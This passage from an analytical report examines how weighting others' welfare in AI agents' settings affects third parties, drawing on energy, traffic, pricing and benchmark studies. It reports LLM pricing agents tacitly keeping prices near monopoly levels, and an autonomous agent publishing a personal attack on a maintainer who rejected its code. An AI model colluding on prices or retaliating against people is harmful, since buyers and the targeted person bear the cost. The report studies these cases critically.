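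Participants' willingness to cooperate did not depend much on others. About 70 percent gave one of the two lowest ratings to a statement that they would not want to be energy efficient if others were not. People might therefore keep considerate settings even if a few neighbours chose selfish ones, although participants did not have to give anything up when they agreed to be considerate. Most respondents were men, and about three quarters had a master's degree, so other households might answer differently.

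This study measured the schedules and answers but simulated the effects on peaks, discomfort and unfairness. The discomfort score counts only how far an appliance's start time moved, though a half-hour delay may matter much more to someone cooking for children than to someone doing laundry.

### Swapping inconvenient times

Some of the discomfort in such schemes is unnecessary, because one household may have to avoid a time it wants while another uses that time without needing it. In *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange*, Khalid and Pournaras (2025) let agents trade these times in a simulation of 1,000 households over 12 hours, divided into five-minute slots. They derived the consumption profiles from simulated power data for the US Pacific Northwest.

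Each agent first chose one of ten schedules, giving weight β to its user's discomfort and 1 − β to the mismatch between total supply and demand. A higher β therefore means a more selfish choice. The best compromise was β = 0.3. Up to that point, raising β improved comfort considerably and made the mismatch only slightly worse. Above 0.3, comfort improved less and the mismatch grew faster.

The value 0.3 depends on how Khalid and Pournaras measured comfort and mismatch, so another grid might need a different value. It is also not evidence of what users would choose for themselves, because the researchers gave all users the same β in each test.

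Once the agents had chosen schedules, they could swap the amounts of electricity they used in particular time slots. These swaps left total demand unchanged, so they did not harm anyone outside the trade. At low values of β, more than 80 percent of agents had schedules that could be improved, and about 60 percent found a suitable partner. Selfish agents gained less from swapping because more of them already had the times they wanted.

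The swaps may not be as harmless for the partner as Khalid and Pournaras suggest. An agent accepts a request if its current amount in that slot is not the one its user prefers. Suppose the user wants 5 units and has 4. The agent could trade those 4 for 0, which would leave its user further from the preferred schedule. A safer rule would compare the partner's discomfort before and after the trade.

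More selfish settings (higher β) lowered the standard deviation of discomfort but raised its Gini coefficient, so the outcome became fairer by the first measure and less fair by the second. Suppose, for example, that five of ten households have a discomfort of 0.4 and the other five 0.6. The standard deviation and the Gini coefficient are both 0.1. If nine households instead have no discomfort and one has 0.2, everyone is better off and the standard deviation falls to 0.06, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.9 because one household bears all the remaining discomfort. Swapping reduced the standard deviation and, for most values of β, the Gini coefficient too.

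The agents exchanged information through a tree-shaped network, and part of the burden depended on an agent's position in it, which no user chose. At β = 0.75, agents near the top came close to their ideal schedules, while many at the bottom had little chance to improve theirs. An operator could rotate the positions so that the same households do not always bear this burden.

### Queues for car chargers

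Qin, Sorici and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Charging Infrastructure via Decentralized Coordination of Electric Vehicles at Scale*, gave each driver's agent a similar weight. They simulated drivers' choices and queues at 91 charging stations in Paris, each with three charging points. They took the stations' locations and popularity from real records, and the timing of requests from data on cars in South Korea.

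An agent with β = 1 considers only the distance to a station and the queue its user can see, while an agent with β = 0 considers only how evenly the queues are spread across the city. The harm from selfish choices falls on other drivers. In a small example from the paper, two drivers see a free charging point at ten o'clock and both head for it. The first arrives at once and charges for 30 minutes, so the second, who arrives ten minutes later, has to wait 20 minutes.

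When charging points were scarce, reducing every agent's β from 1 to 0.25 cut the time spent in queues by 84 percent. Total waiting time, which includes travel, fell by 38 percent, although drivers travelled further. Reducing β to 0 increased total waiting time, because agents that ignored their own users' inconvenience sent them on longer trips. When charging points were plentiful, selfish settings did little harm.

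Qin and colleagues therefore propose adjusting β throughout the day. Their system recommends a more selfish weight when an agent has many free charging points within range, and a more altruistic one when it expects many other cars to need them. In the simulation, this led to shorter waits than a fixed weight of 0.5. It also gives regulators a reason not to set a single value of β in law, since a value that is harmless at noon may make everyone wait longer at six.

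Drivers could ignore the recommendation. As the share of completely selfish drivers rose from 0 to 99 percent, the average wait grew by only about ten minutes, but at 100 percent it surged. Qin and colleagues see this as evidence that the system can withstand selfish users, but the sudden jump is suspicious. If the simulated days had about 180 requests, as in the Korean data, then 1 percent is about two cars, and two considerate drivers could hardly have prevented queues across Paris. At 100 percent the agents also stopped coordinating altogether, which probably explains much of the surge.

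The paper's argument that selfish drivers have a natural incentive to cooperate is also weak. Qin and colleagues say that each could save about 18 minutes by following the recommendations, but this figure compares a city where everyone coordinates with one where nobody does. A driver deciding alone needs to know what happens if only his own agent becomes selfish. He might wait less while the others wait slightly more, as in any social dilemma.

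### Agents rewarded for fairness

A single weight on "the system" can hide conflicts between social goals. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) separated some of these goals in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*. They trained agents for a simulated neighbourhood of 20 homes, five offices and a school, and for another about four times as large. The agents decided how much energy to consume, store, buy and sell, and energy was usually scarce. The rewards covered the user's comfort, equal comfort across buildings, and restraint in using the shared supply.

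To reward equality, Chaput and colleagues compared how equal the buildings' comfort was with and without each agent's contribution. Each agent could therefore learn what difference it made, which Wei and colleagues' pairs could not easily learn from their average reward.

An agent that pursues only one social goal may serve its user badly. For example, it could avoid overusing the shared supply by consuming nothing. Chaput and colleagues therefore also combined the scores for restraint and comfort, both as a weighted sum, with 80 percent of the weight on restraint, and as a product.

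Suppose an agent scores 0.1 for restraint and 0.9 for comfort. The weighted sum gives 0.26 with 80 percent of the weight on restraint, but would give 0.74 if comfort had that weight instead. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09 and leaves no weights for a user to adjust. This makes it harder for an agent to compensate for harming others by making its own user very comfortable. An agent also cannot make up for a freezing home by saving a lot of electricity.

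In some runs, the researchers changed the goals during the simulation to imitate a change in society's values. Agents received rewards only for restraint at first, then also for equality after 2,000 steps and for comfort after 6,000. Two new learning algorithms adapted to the changes and performed better than two standard ones. This is some evidence that a common setting could be corrected later. But every building had the same goals at any given time, so the experiment does not show whether buildings with considerate goals would suffer if some of their neighbours had selfish ones.

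### Idealists next to opportunists

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids*, simulated a mixed community of 30 electricity users who also produce power. They assigned each user one of six personality types at random. At every step, each user decided whether to reduce demand. The payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma with the same numbers as Ao and Wu's, so a user who cut back alone got nothing.

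Idealists ended with a 45 percent tendency to cooperate, followed by conformists and pragmatists at 38 percent each, strategists at 27 percent, sceptics at 25 percent and opportunists at 22 percent. These differences partly reflect the design, because the decision formula made idealists more inclined to cooperate from the start and opportunists less so. An idealist surrounded by opportunists would often have received nothing for cutting back. However, de Curtò and de Zarzà do not report what each type earned, and they did not vary the mix of types, so their results cannot show how many opportunists such a community could tolerate.

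The experiment mainly tested persuasion. Every five steps, a coordinator sent messages asking six users to reduce demand, and a language model judged how much each message changed the recipient's willingness to do so. By the end, 33.3 percent of decisions were cooperative when the messages followed a structured plan, compared with 28 percent without messages. Each figure appears to cover 300 decisions, so the difference is 16 decisions and could be due to chance.

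The difference in who responded was much larger. Messages persuaded users with low resistance, mainly idealists and conformists, 85 to 100 percent of the time, and the most resistant types less than 5 percent of the time. The coordinator never contacted sceptics, because its targeting rule avoided resistant users. An operator that uses such messages to maximise cooperation may therefore keep asking the most considerate households to give up more, while everyone benefits from the lower peak.

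de Curtò and de Zarzà did not let language models make the decisions themselves, because models used in that way cooperated almost regardless of conditions on the grid. The models in *Draining the Energy Commons* behaved very differently when told to keep their own households supplied.

### The same schedule in every home

Users can cause a harmful peak in electricity demand without being selfish. Many smart thermostats turn the heating down at night and warm the home before its owners wake. In IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids*, Max Zhang, an engineer at Cornell University, explains that this is sensible for one home but causes a spike in demand if everyone keeps the same default time, such as 6 a.m. About 40 percent of US homes had smart thermostats in 2021.

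*Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (Zhang and Zachary Lee, 2022) uses data from real Ecobee thermostats to study homes that replace gas or oil heating with electricity. If hundreds of homes started heating at 6 a.m., demand would peak at about 6:05, according to Industrial News. That is roughly an hour before daylight in a New York winter, so solar panels cannot help, and Rives (2022) raises the same concern. Power companies might have to burn more fossil fuel, and households without smart thermostats would share the cost.

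The thermostat data are real, but the strain on the grid is mostly a forecast. One of the researchers told Utility Dive, "I'm not saying we have this problem right now", explaining that relatively few homes have heat pumps. The findings show that people's schedules could create a new peak, but not that thermostats have already raised neighbours' bills.

The thermostat owners had also volunteered to share their data, so they may not be typical. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) studies an emergency request in Michigan using data from the same programme, and raises the concern that such volunteers may be more willing than other people to contribute to the public good. It also cites earlier research in which smart thermostats alone did not save energy, partly because users overrode them. Overrides could reduce the benefit of a helpful default, but they could also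 reduce the harm from a bad one if people choose different times.

Similar responses can make a peak in electricity demand worse. In the simulations in *Values of Coordinated Residential Space Heating in Demand Response Provision* (2022), homes heating at the same time caused large swings in total demand. When homes optimised their heating separately, they all responded to the same electricity prices, even though a large enough shift in demand would make those prices out of date. Coordinated control reduced the original morning peak by 26 percent and the evening peak by 28 percent.

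An operator can cause the same problem by sending one command to every device. *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) describes a simulated group of thermostat-controlled devices that normally drew 60 MW. The operator switched them all off for ten minutes. Many rooms grew too warm, so when the thermostats resumed control, more devices than usual switched on together. Demand rose above 100 MW and then kept rising and falling, because many devices were now running in step.

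Staggering the devices' return would have reduced that peak, but users could not have prevented it by caring more about their neighbours. Zhang and Lee suggest staggering morning heating too. A manufacturer could give each thermostat a slightly different default start time, much as Britain's random delay staggers car charging, and few owners would notice.

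## When altruistic settings leave others worse off

On some roads and in most markets, agents that give more weight to others can do them more harm. A regulator who wants to protect third parties therefore can't just set a minimum for w and treat any higher value as safe.

### Two roads

In the simplest traffic example, a higher w has the intended effect. Drivers travel between two towns by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes one hour, and the narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so selfish drivers all choose it, and every trip takes an hour.

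Now suppose that 20 percent of the cars have agents with w = 1. On the narrow road, such an agent's own trip takes x hours and its presence adds a total of x hours to the other cars' trips, so the agent treats the road as taking 2x. Even with all the altruistic cars gone, 2x is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is more than the hour on the wide road. The altruists therefore stay on the wide road and still take an hour, while everyone else now takes 0.8 hours. The average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 hours.

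Nobody is worse off than when every car is selfish, though each altruist could save 0.2 hours by becoming selfish. As more cars become altruistic, the average travel time falls, reaching its minimum of 0.75 hours when half the traffic is on each road.

In traffic routing, the price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. Here, with selfish drivers, it is 1 / 0.75, or 4/3. That is the highest it can be for selfish drivers on any network where delays rise linearly with traffic.

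Even on these two roads, w can be too high. If every agent had w = 3, each would count the narrow road as 4x, only a quarter of the cars would use it, and the average would rise to about 0.81.

### Sacrifices that help nobody

Adding a third road can make altruism useless or worse. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied traffic in which some cars are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. The worst case needs only three parallel roads, one of which the altruistic cars may not use. Suppose that half the cars drive themselves, and that the city bans them from the wide road:

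| Road | Travel time (hours) | Users if everyone is selfish | Users if self-driving cars have w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | Nobody | Self-driving cars |
| Narrow | 2 × share of traffic | Self-driving cars | Human drivers |
| Wide | 1 | Human drivers | Nobody |

If everyone is selfish, every trip takes an hour, which is the lowest possible average. If the self-driving cars are altruistic, their trips take two hours and the average rises to 1.5 hours.

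An altruistic agent on the narrow road counts its own hour plus an hour of delay to others. That equals the two hours on the long road, so it is just willing to switch. (At 1.99 hours, it would definitely switch.) But as soon as it leaves, the narrow road becomes slightly faster than the wide one, and a human driver takes its place. This continues until all the self-driving cars are on the long road. The narrow road is as full as before, and the human drivers still take an hour.

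The altruistic agents wrongly assumed that everyone else would keep to their routes. An agent that foresaw the human driver's response would know that leaving the narrow road helped nobody, and would stay on it at any w. The harm also disappears if the human drivers have w = 1 too, because they then leave the narrow road free for the cars that have no other good route.

Brown proves how bad such cases can get in series-parallel networks, which planners can build by joining roads end to end or side by side. If a share s of the traffic is selfish and delay rises with at most the p-th power of traffic, total delay can reach

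1 + p × (the smaller of s and 1 − s)

times what it would be if everyone were selfish. With straight-line delays (p = 1) and an even split, this is 1.5, which exceeds the 4/3 that selfishness can cost. With p = 4, the figures are 3 and about 2.15. The comparison in Brown's title is between two worst cases, however, and they come from different networks and have different baselines. It does not mean that a mixed population is usually worse than a selfish one.

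In these networks, altruism never leaves the selfish drivers as a group worse off. The users of the altruistic agents bear the loss. A rule that required self-driving cars to be altruistic could therefore make each of their passengers' trips an hour longer without shortening anyone else's.

Tolls can fail in the same way, since a charge equal to the harm a driver causes works like w = 1. If half the drivers pay the toll and the other half ignore it, the three roads fill up exactly as before. The argument for charging users for the harm they cause therefore depends on charging nearly all of them.

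### Conditions that make altruism safe

Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, found conditions that rule out this kind of harm. If the network is series-parallel and every car may use every route through it, replacing selfish cars with fully altruistic ones never raises total delay, even when only a few are replaced.

Both conditions matter. The three-road example violates the first. Hill and Brown describe a network that violates the second, because drivers on one stretch of road may not turn onto another. When half the traffic becomes altruistic, those drivers take a longer bypass to relieve two busy stretches, and selfish drivers respond by using both stretches in a single trip. Total delay rises from 4 to 5.

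Real cities have banned turns, bus lanes and streets that only residents may use. Most of their road networks are also not series-parallel, since a single link between the middles of two parallel roads breaks the pattern. The theorem covers only cars with w = 0 or w = 1, and a limit would more likely require a value in between. The theorem is therefore more useful as a list of conditions to check than as a guarantee for any particular city.

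There is an older guarantee for simpler choices. In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) consider agents that each pick one option from a list open to all, such as a road or a charging station, where delay rises in a straight line with the number of users. If a share a of the agents is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

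(4 − 2a) / (3 − a).

This limit falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the agents are altruistic and 1 when all of them are. In the two-road example, where 20 percent of agents are altruistic, the ratio is 0.84 / 0.75 = 1.12, below the limit of 1.29.

The guarantee assumes that each agent settles on one option. Suppose instead that ten agents choose at random among ten identical roads, and each car's delay equals the number of cars on its road. The lowest possible total delay is 10, but random choice produces 19 on average. No agent can improve on that by changing only its own choice, whatever its w. The agents have no way to decide who goes where, like two households that both move to the same later hour.

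### Altruists who get stuck

When each agent needs several resources at once, altruism can make the worst outcome worse. Chen and colleagues report that if all agents have the same w, the price of anarchy for straight-line delays can be as high as

(5 + 4w) / (2 + w),

which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for fully altruistic ones.

Their example has three agents, each with a short route and a long one. Total delay is 9 if all three take their short routes and 27 (with w = 1) if all take their long ones. When all start on their long routes, an agent that switches alone cuts its own delay from 9 to 8 but adds 1 to the others' combined delay, so an altruistic agent has no reason to switch. A selfish agent would switch, and the others would then gain by following, which would bring total delay down to 9.

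The effect is much stronger when people share a fixed cost. Suppose ten households split the 20 it costs to run an old heating plant, although a new plant that costs 1 could serve them all. A household that switched alone would pay 1 instead of 2, so a selfish household would switch. But the other nine would then pay 2 more in total. With w = 0.5, the household counts that as a cost of 1, which cancels its saving, so it stays. Because each household is reluctant to burden the rest, all ten can keep paying 2 each when they could be paying 0.1.

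These are worst cases. Chen and colleagues also show that the best equilibrium tends to improve as w rises. For straight-line delays, its total delay is at most 2 / (1 + w) times the lowest possible, so fully altruistic agents always have an optimal equilibrium available. An operator who can move the agents there together, perhaps by announcing a date for everyone to switch to the new plant, gets the benefit of their altruism and avoids the worse equilibria.

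Some altruism extends only to members of a group. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hayrapetyan and others on drivers who form coalitions and minimise only their own members' total delay. Such coalitions can leave drivers as a whole worse off than if every driver had been selfish.

### Sellers who care about each other

When agents in a market care only about people in a particular group, everyone outside the group can end up paying more. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs 10 per unit to make. Each seller's agent decides how many units to sell, and if they sell Q units in total, the price is 100 − Q.

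If one agent sells 30 units, the other earns (60 − q) × q from selling q units, which is highest at q = 30. Two selfish agents therefore sell 60 units in total at a price of 40. If each agent fully values the other's profit, it also considers that every extra unit lowers the price the other receives. The two agents then sell only 45 units in total, at a price of 55.

| Whose gains each agent counts | Units sold | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
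|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own user's | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Both sellers' | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| Both sellers' and the buyers' | 90 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid. When the sellers start to care about each other, their joint profit rises by 225 and the buyers lose 787.5. Of that loss, 675 comes from paying 15 more for each of the 45 units they still buy, and 112.5 comes from the 15 units they no longer buy.

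A partial weight on the other seller's profit does less damage than a full one. If each agent gives that profit a weight of w and the buyers no weight, it sells 90 / (3 + w) units. At w = 0.5, the price is about 48.6. If the agents gave full weight to both the other seller and the buyers, they would produce the last row of the table, which has the highest total, although sellers with any fixed costs would go out of business. The damage in the middle row comes from counting some third parties (the other seller) and leaving out others (the buyers).

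A developer could cause this harm unintentionally. An agent that learns to be considerate towards whoever it deals with will probably notice the rival whose prices it tracks all day before it notices the thousands of buyers it never interacts with.

### What instructions do to prices

So far the sellers' concern for each other has been an assumption. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested how language models set prices under ordinary instructions. Two copies of GPT-4, each acting for one seller, set prices for 300 rounds. They saw each other's past prices but could not communicate. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, which sellers would charge if each maximised its own profit in a single round, is about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

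Fish and colleagues told all the agents to maximise their user's long-run profit, but ended the instructions in one of two ways. In one version, they told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit-focused version led to much higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's.

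The reminder about lower prices seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. They already knew what it said, since agents with the profit-focused ending gave the same answer when asked. But agents with that ending wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's written plan, and let it choose again. Agents set higher prices when the new plan was about avoiding a price war and lower prices when it was about undercutting the competitor.

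Neither ending mentioned the rival's welfare, so this experiment did not vary w. The agents kept prices high to avoid retaliation, which is a selfish motive. Still, the experiment shows that a sentence most users would consider harmless can cost buyers money, and buyers have no setting of their own to change. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with GPT-5.2, so the problem is not limited to old models.

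Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and then tried three ways of lowering prices. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second was a charge that grew with how long and how far a seller overpriced, which the agents could notice only through their profits. The last was a third seller that set random prices around the competitive level.

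| Measure | Average price, profit-focused ending | Average price, undercutting ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 |
| Charge for overpricing | 1.508 | 1.432 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | 1.290 |

The competitive price was 1.47 with two sellers and about 1.38 with three. The charge brought prices close to the competitive level without changing the agents' instructions, which supports governing the market instead of the agents. However, Garra ran each combination only seven times, and the third seller also took customers from the other two, so part of its effect is ordinary competition.

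The agents' written plans show why it is risky to judge a setting by how considerate it sounds. Sentences about cooperative pricing, stability and mutual optimisation were the most typical of the profit-focused ending, appearing almost nine times as often there as under the other ending. Among these competing sellers, such language accompanied the higher prices, though a regulator would welcome it from agents sharing a power line.

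The number of sellers also affects prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents charged about 22 percent more than the competitive price. This markup rose to 36 percent with three agents, then fell to 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Prices also fell when one agent was less patient than the other, and high prices did not last when a language model faced a simpler learning program. These differences between agents protected buyers, which is a reason not to give sellers' agents a common setting, since making them more alike could help them keep prices high.

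### A moral agent that charged less

One experiment did give pricing agents different values. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each, all from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player behaved as it did. The second payoff is based on Kant's rule that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act.

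Lu and colleagues then had pairs of identical agents set prices in the same market, with instructions adapted from those of Fish and colleagues:

| Agent | Average price, profit-focused ending | Average price, undercutting ending |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Rational | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral | 1.639 | 1.436 |

The moral agents charged the least under both endings, and with the undercutting ending they charged slightly less than the competitive price. This seems to contradict the example of the two considerate sellers.

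But the rule they learned should have raised prices. A seller choosing the price that would earn it the most if its rival charged the same would pick the monopoly price. In the two-seller example, an agent that followed the moral version's formula would sell 90 / 3.5 units, the same number as an agent with a weight of 0.5 on its rival's profit, and the price would rise from 40 to about 48.6. Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with a preference for behaviour that everyone could adopt. That explanation works only if the agent also considered buyers, who did not appear in its training examples. The agent may have learned a vaguer idea of decency from the training, or the difference may be partly chance, since there were only three runs for each pair and ending.

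When a moral agent was paired with a rational one under the profit-focused ending, the moral agent charged 1.683 on average and the rational agent charged 1.656. The moral agent tended to pick a price and keep it, so the rational agent could charge slightly less and earn more, much as selfish people profit from cooperative adopters in Ao and Wu's model. Buyers paid more than they did when both agents were moral.

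The study suggests that training can change the prices agents set, but it does not suggest that a developer can predict from the trained values whether prices will rise or fall. A regulator who approved the moral version based on its formula would have expected higher prices and got lower ones. With another model or market, prices could instead be higher than expected.

### What a limit has to specify

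A rule such as "w must be at least 0.5" also needs to specify whose costs count. Suppose some households have batteries and buy electricity on some evenings and sell it on others. When such a household buys, an agent that gives weight to the neighbours' costs will avoid the peak and keep their bills down. But if the agent gives weight only to other battery owners, it will hold power back at the peak when the household sells, and everyone without a battery will pay more. The rule therefore has to cover buyers as well as sellers. Where agents compete to sell, the safest weight on a rival's profit is 0 unless the agent gives buyers at least as much weight.

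A rule for roads also has to specify which vehicles it covers and where they can go. Requiring altruism only from self-driving cars creates the mixed traffic that Brown studied, and banning those cars from some streets creates the unequal access that makes such traffic harmful. Before imposing the rule, a city could run a traffic model to compare total delay and each group's delay at several levels of adoption. A small pilot would not be enough, because if delay rises linearly with traffic, the worst possible increase in a series-parallel network is 5 percent when one car in twenty is altruistic but 50 percent when half are.

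## Whether limits on settings can be checked and enforced

A well-chosen limit on w protects people only if agents behave as their settings imply and someone can find out when they don't.

### How closely agents follow a written setting

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks that each put two values in conflict. The agent works in a simulated software environment, and its instructions don't mention the conflict. To give an invented example, an agent might be able to finish a report on time only by opening a colleague's private files. Psychologists checked two reference solutions for each task, one favouring each value. A language model then used a checklist to score the agent's actions on each value, apparently from 0 to 10. To rank the values, Dong and colleagues gave each one a strength, θ, fitted so that the chance of an agent favouring value A over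 value B is about θA / (θA + θB).

The 14 models had broadly similar priorities when they received no special instructions. On a list of five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), 11 of them put care or loyalty first. But scores for a single value could differ greatly, with Grok 4.20 at 7.80 for authority and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 2.09. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 3.49 for care, far below the average of 6.35, yet it ranked concern for others first on a separate list of 14 everyday values. A regulator who tested it on only one of the lists could misjudge how it treats third parties.

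Dong and colleagues then tried to change the order of the five moral values in three models. They chose target orders as far as possible from each model's usual one and delivered them in two ways. One was a prompt to a bare-bones agent. The other was a "skill", a packaged set of instructions for an agent running in a harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and files. The table shows how many of the five values ended up in exactly the right place. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow from the averages in the paper:

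| Model | Target order | Correct with prompt | Correct with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Care, authority, purity, loyalty, fairness | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Authority, fairness, purity, care, loyalty | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Purity, authority, fairness, care, loyalty | 3 | 3 |

The prompts put an average of 1.3 values in the right place, little better than the one expected from a random order. This measure counts only exact places, so it can understate a prompt's effect. In GPT-5.4, for example, the prompt moved care from fifth place to second. Skills put an average of 3.7 values in the right place. They could also make an agent less considerate, as when GPT-5.4's fairness score fell from 7.40 to 5.51 under a skill that ranked fairness last.

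The comparison favours skills, because Dong and colleagues counted only the best harness for each model and tested the prompts without any of those harnesses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the harness, or from picking the best of several results. The experiment does establish that an agent can follow a written order of values closely with one combination of model and software and hardly at all with another.

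Changing only the harness, with no instructions about values, moved most scores by more than one point and about a quarter of them by more than two. The direction was hard to predict. For example, the Codex harness made GPT-5.4 less closed-minded but Kimi K2.5 more closed-minded. Dong and colleagues describe these shifts as comparable to the differences between model families, but they compare shifts in single values with differences in averages over many values, and averages vary less. On a single value, authority, two models differed by 5.7 points.

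A regulator who wanted to approve a setting would have to test it with each model and harness that people use, and test it again after major updates. Asking the model about its values would not be enough, because Dong and colleagues found that the same model could show different priorities in multiple-choice questions than in agent tasks.

### What other people can see

The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents from different companies, requires each agent to make an "Agent Card" available. According to Ao and Wu, the card describes the agent's identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements, but does not certify any limits on its behaviour. A seller's agent could learn from the card which company supplies the buyer's agent, but not whether the buyer has told that agent to lie.

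This falls short of what Ao and Wu's moral AI requires, because other people have to see that it cannot defect. Promising a w of at least 0.5 on the card would not help much, because a selfish user could make the same promise. Someone independent would have to confirm that the limit was in place and that the agent was still running the software they had inspected. Even then, the card would be useful only to those who deal with the agent directly, which excludes people such as a cyclist being passed by a car.

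Studies cited by Ao and Wu have found that models leave recognisable traces in their writing style, so other people can sometimes guess which model they are dealing with. But they can learn little from this about what the model's user has asked for.

Ao and Wu also mention older ways of making a promise credible, such as posting a bond that the owner forfeits by breaking the promise. A bond can work even if nobody sees the setting. In the five-person example, a selfish user gains 10 by acting. If the others would catch the act a quarter of the time, a bond of more than 40 makes the expected loss larger than the gain, even for an agent with w = 0.

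A bond depends on checking what the agent does rather than how its user has configured it. Checking conduct also catches harm from faulty software as well as from selfish settings, and it doesn't require users to reveal their values, which may reflect their religion or health. Checking settings can stop harm before it happens. If a million cars offer the same five profiles, a regulator can also examine those five instead of a million drivers.

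Small harms are especially hard to detect from conduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars average 4 lane changes per trip in a permitted profile and 6 in a banned one. If lane changes occur at random, a car in the permitted profile will still make 6 or more on about one trip in five, so a single trip is weak evidence of which profile was active. Over 40 similar trips, the expected totals are 160 and 240, and chance would rarely move either total by as much as 40, half the gap between them. A driver in the next lane sees only part of one trip, but the manufacturer may have records of all 40. A rule requiring companies to record the active profile on every trip would let a regulator check both the setting and its effects.

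### Rolling stops and Mad Max

In the rolling-stop recall, the setting's role is certain because the function worked only if the driver had enabled it. Tesla's filing with NHTSA does not name the profiles involved. Claims Journal (2022) mentions only "Assertive", but The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs* lists "Average" as well. If The Drive is right, some drivers may have enabled rolling stops without looking for an aggressive setting.

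Tesla released the function on 20 October 2020. NHTSA met the company to discuss it on 10 and 19 January 2022, almost 15 months later, after it had attracted attention on social media. On 20 January, Tesla decided to disable it in all 53,822 affected cars. There were no known crashes, so the regulator was acting on a risk rather than on behalf of an identified victim.

Enforcement was easy for several reasons. The function appeared to violate state laws that already required a full stop, so nobody had to decide how much risk a driver may impose on others. The software's operating conditions were explicit. Tesla could also remove the function from every car with an update, so NHTSA did not have to find out which drivers had enabled it.

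Mad Max is harder to judge. Speeding breaks a clear rule, but frequent lane changes can disrupt traffic even when each one is legal. The social-media posts that prompted NHTSA's questions suggest that some cars were speeding in this mode, but they don't identify anyone injured because of it. NHTSA's wider investigation covers 2.9 million Teslas, according to Claims Journal (2025), but without a breakdown by profile it doesn't show whether Mad Max caused any injuries.

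To measure the effect of the Mad Max profile, testers could run the same car on the same route in each profile and record its speed, its lane changes and how often other vehicles had to brake. This would be more reliable than comparing the crash rates of drivers who use Mad Max with those of other drivers, because people who choose Mad Max may be in more of a hurry or use busier roads. It would also avoid waiting for enough crashes to detect a difference.

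### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

MJ Rathbun's persona file had a limit under the heading "The Only Real Rule": don't be an "asshole" and don't leak private information. Everything else was "fair game". The agent still published an attack of about 1,100 words on Shambaugh. The rule was vague, and it competed with instructions to hold strong opinions and push back. Even human readers disagreed about who had behaved badly. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its blog.

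It is unclear how much of the persona file the agent's operator chose. He ran the agent on OpenClaw, one of the harnesses in Agent-ValueBench. OpenClaw's default persona file includes text inviting the agent to rewrite it. According to Shambaugh, the operator does not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added or changed. Shambaugh thinks a person wrote the free-speech line and the one about being a "God", partly because both contain spelling or grammar mistakes. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so the same file may have had different effects on different days.

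The operator's other instructions gave the agent a lot of freedom. He told it to blog frequently, and when it reported comments on its code, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He bases this partly on the agent's activity log, in which the attack appears eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. These are the victim's own estimates, and much of the other evidence comes from the operator, who is anonymous and has an interest in playing down his role.

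The evidence that the persona file caused the attack is also circumstantial. The post fits the file's tone, but the default file encourages agents to have opinions too, so the agent might have written something similar with it. Researchers could test this by giving many copies of an agent the same rejection, half with the operator's file and half with the default, and comparing how many in each group retaliate.

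Matplotlib's rule on agents required a human in the loop for new code, and Shambaugh closed the proposal on that basis. But the project could not control what the agent published on its own blog. When the agent told its operator about the negative reaction, he replied only that it should "act more professional", and he left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a public response. He later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive.

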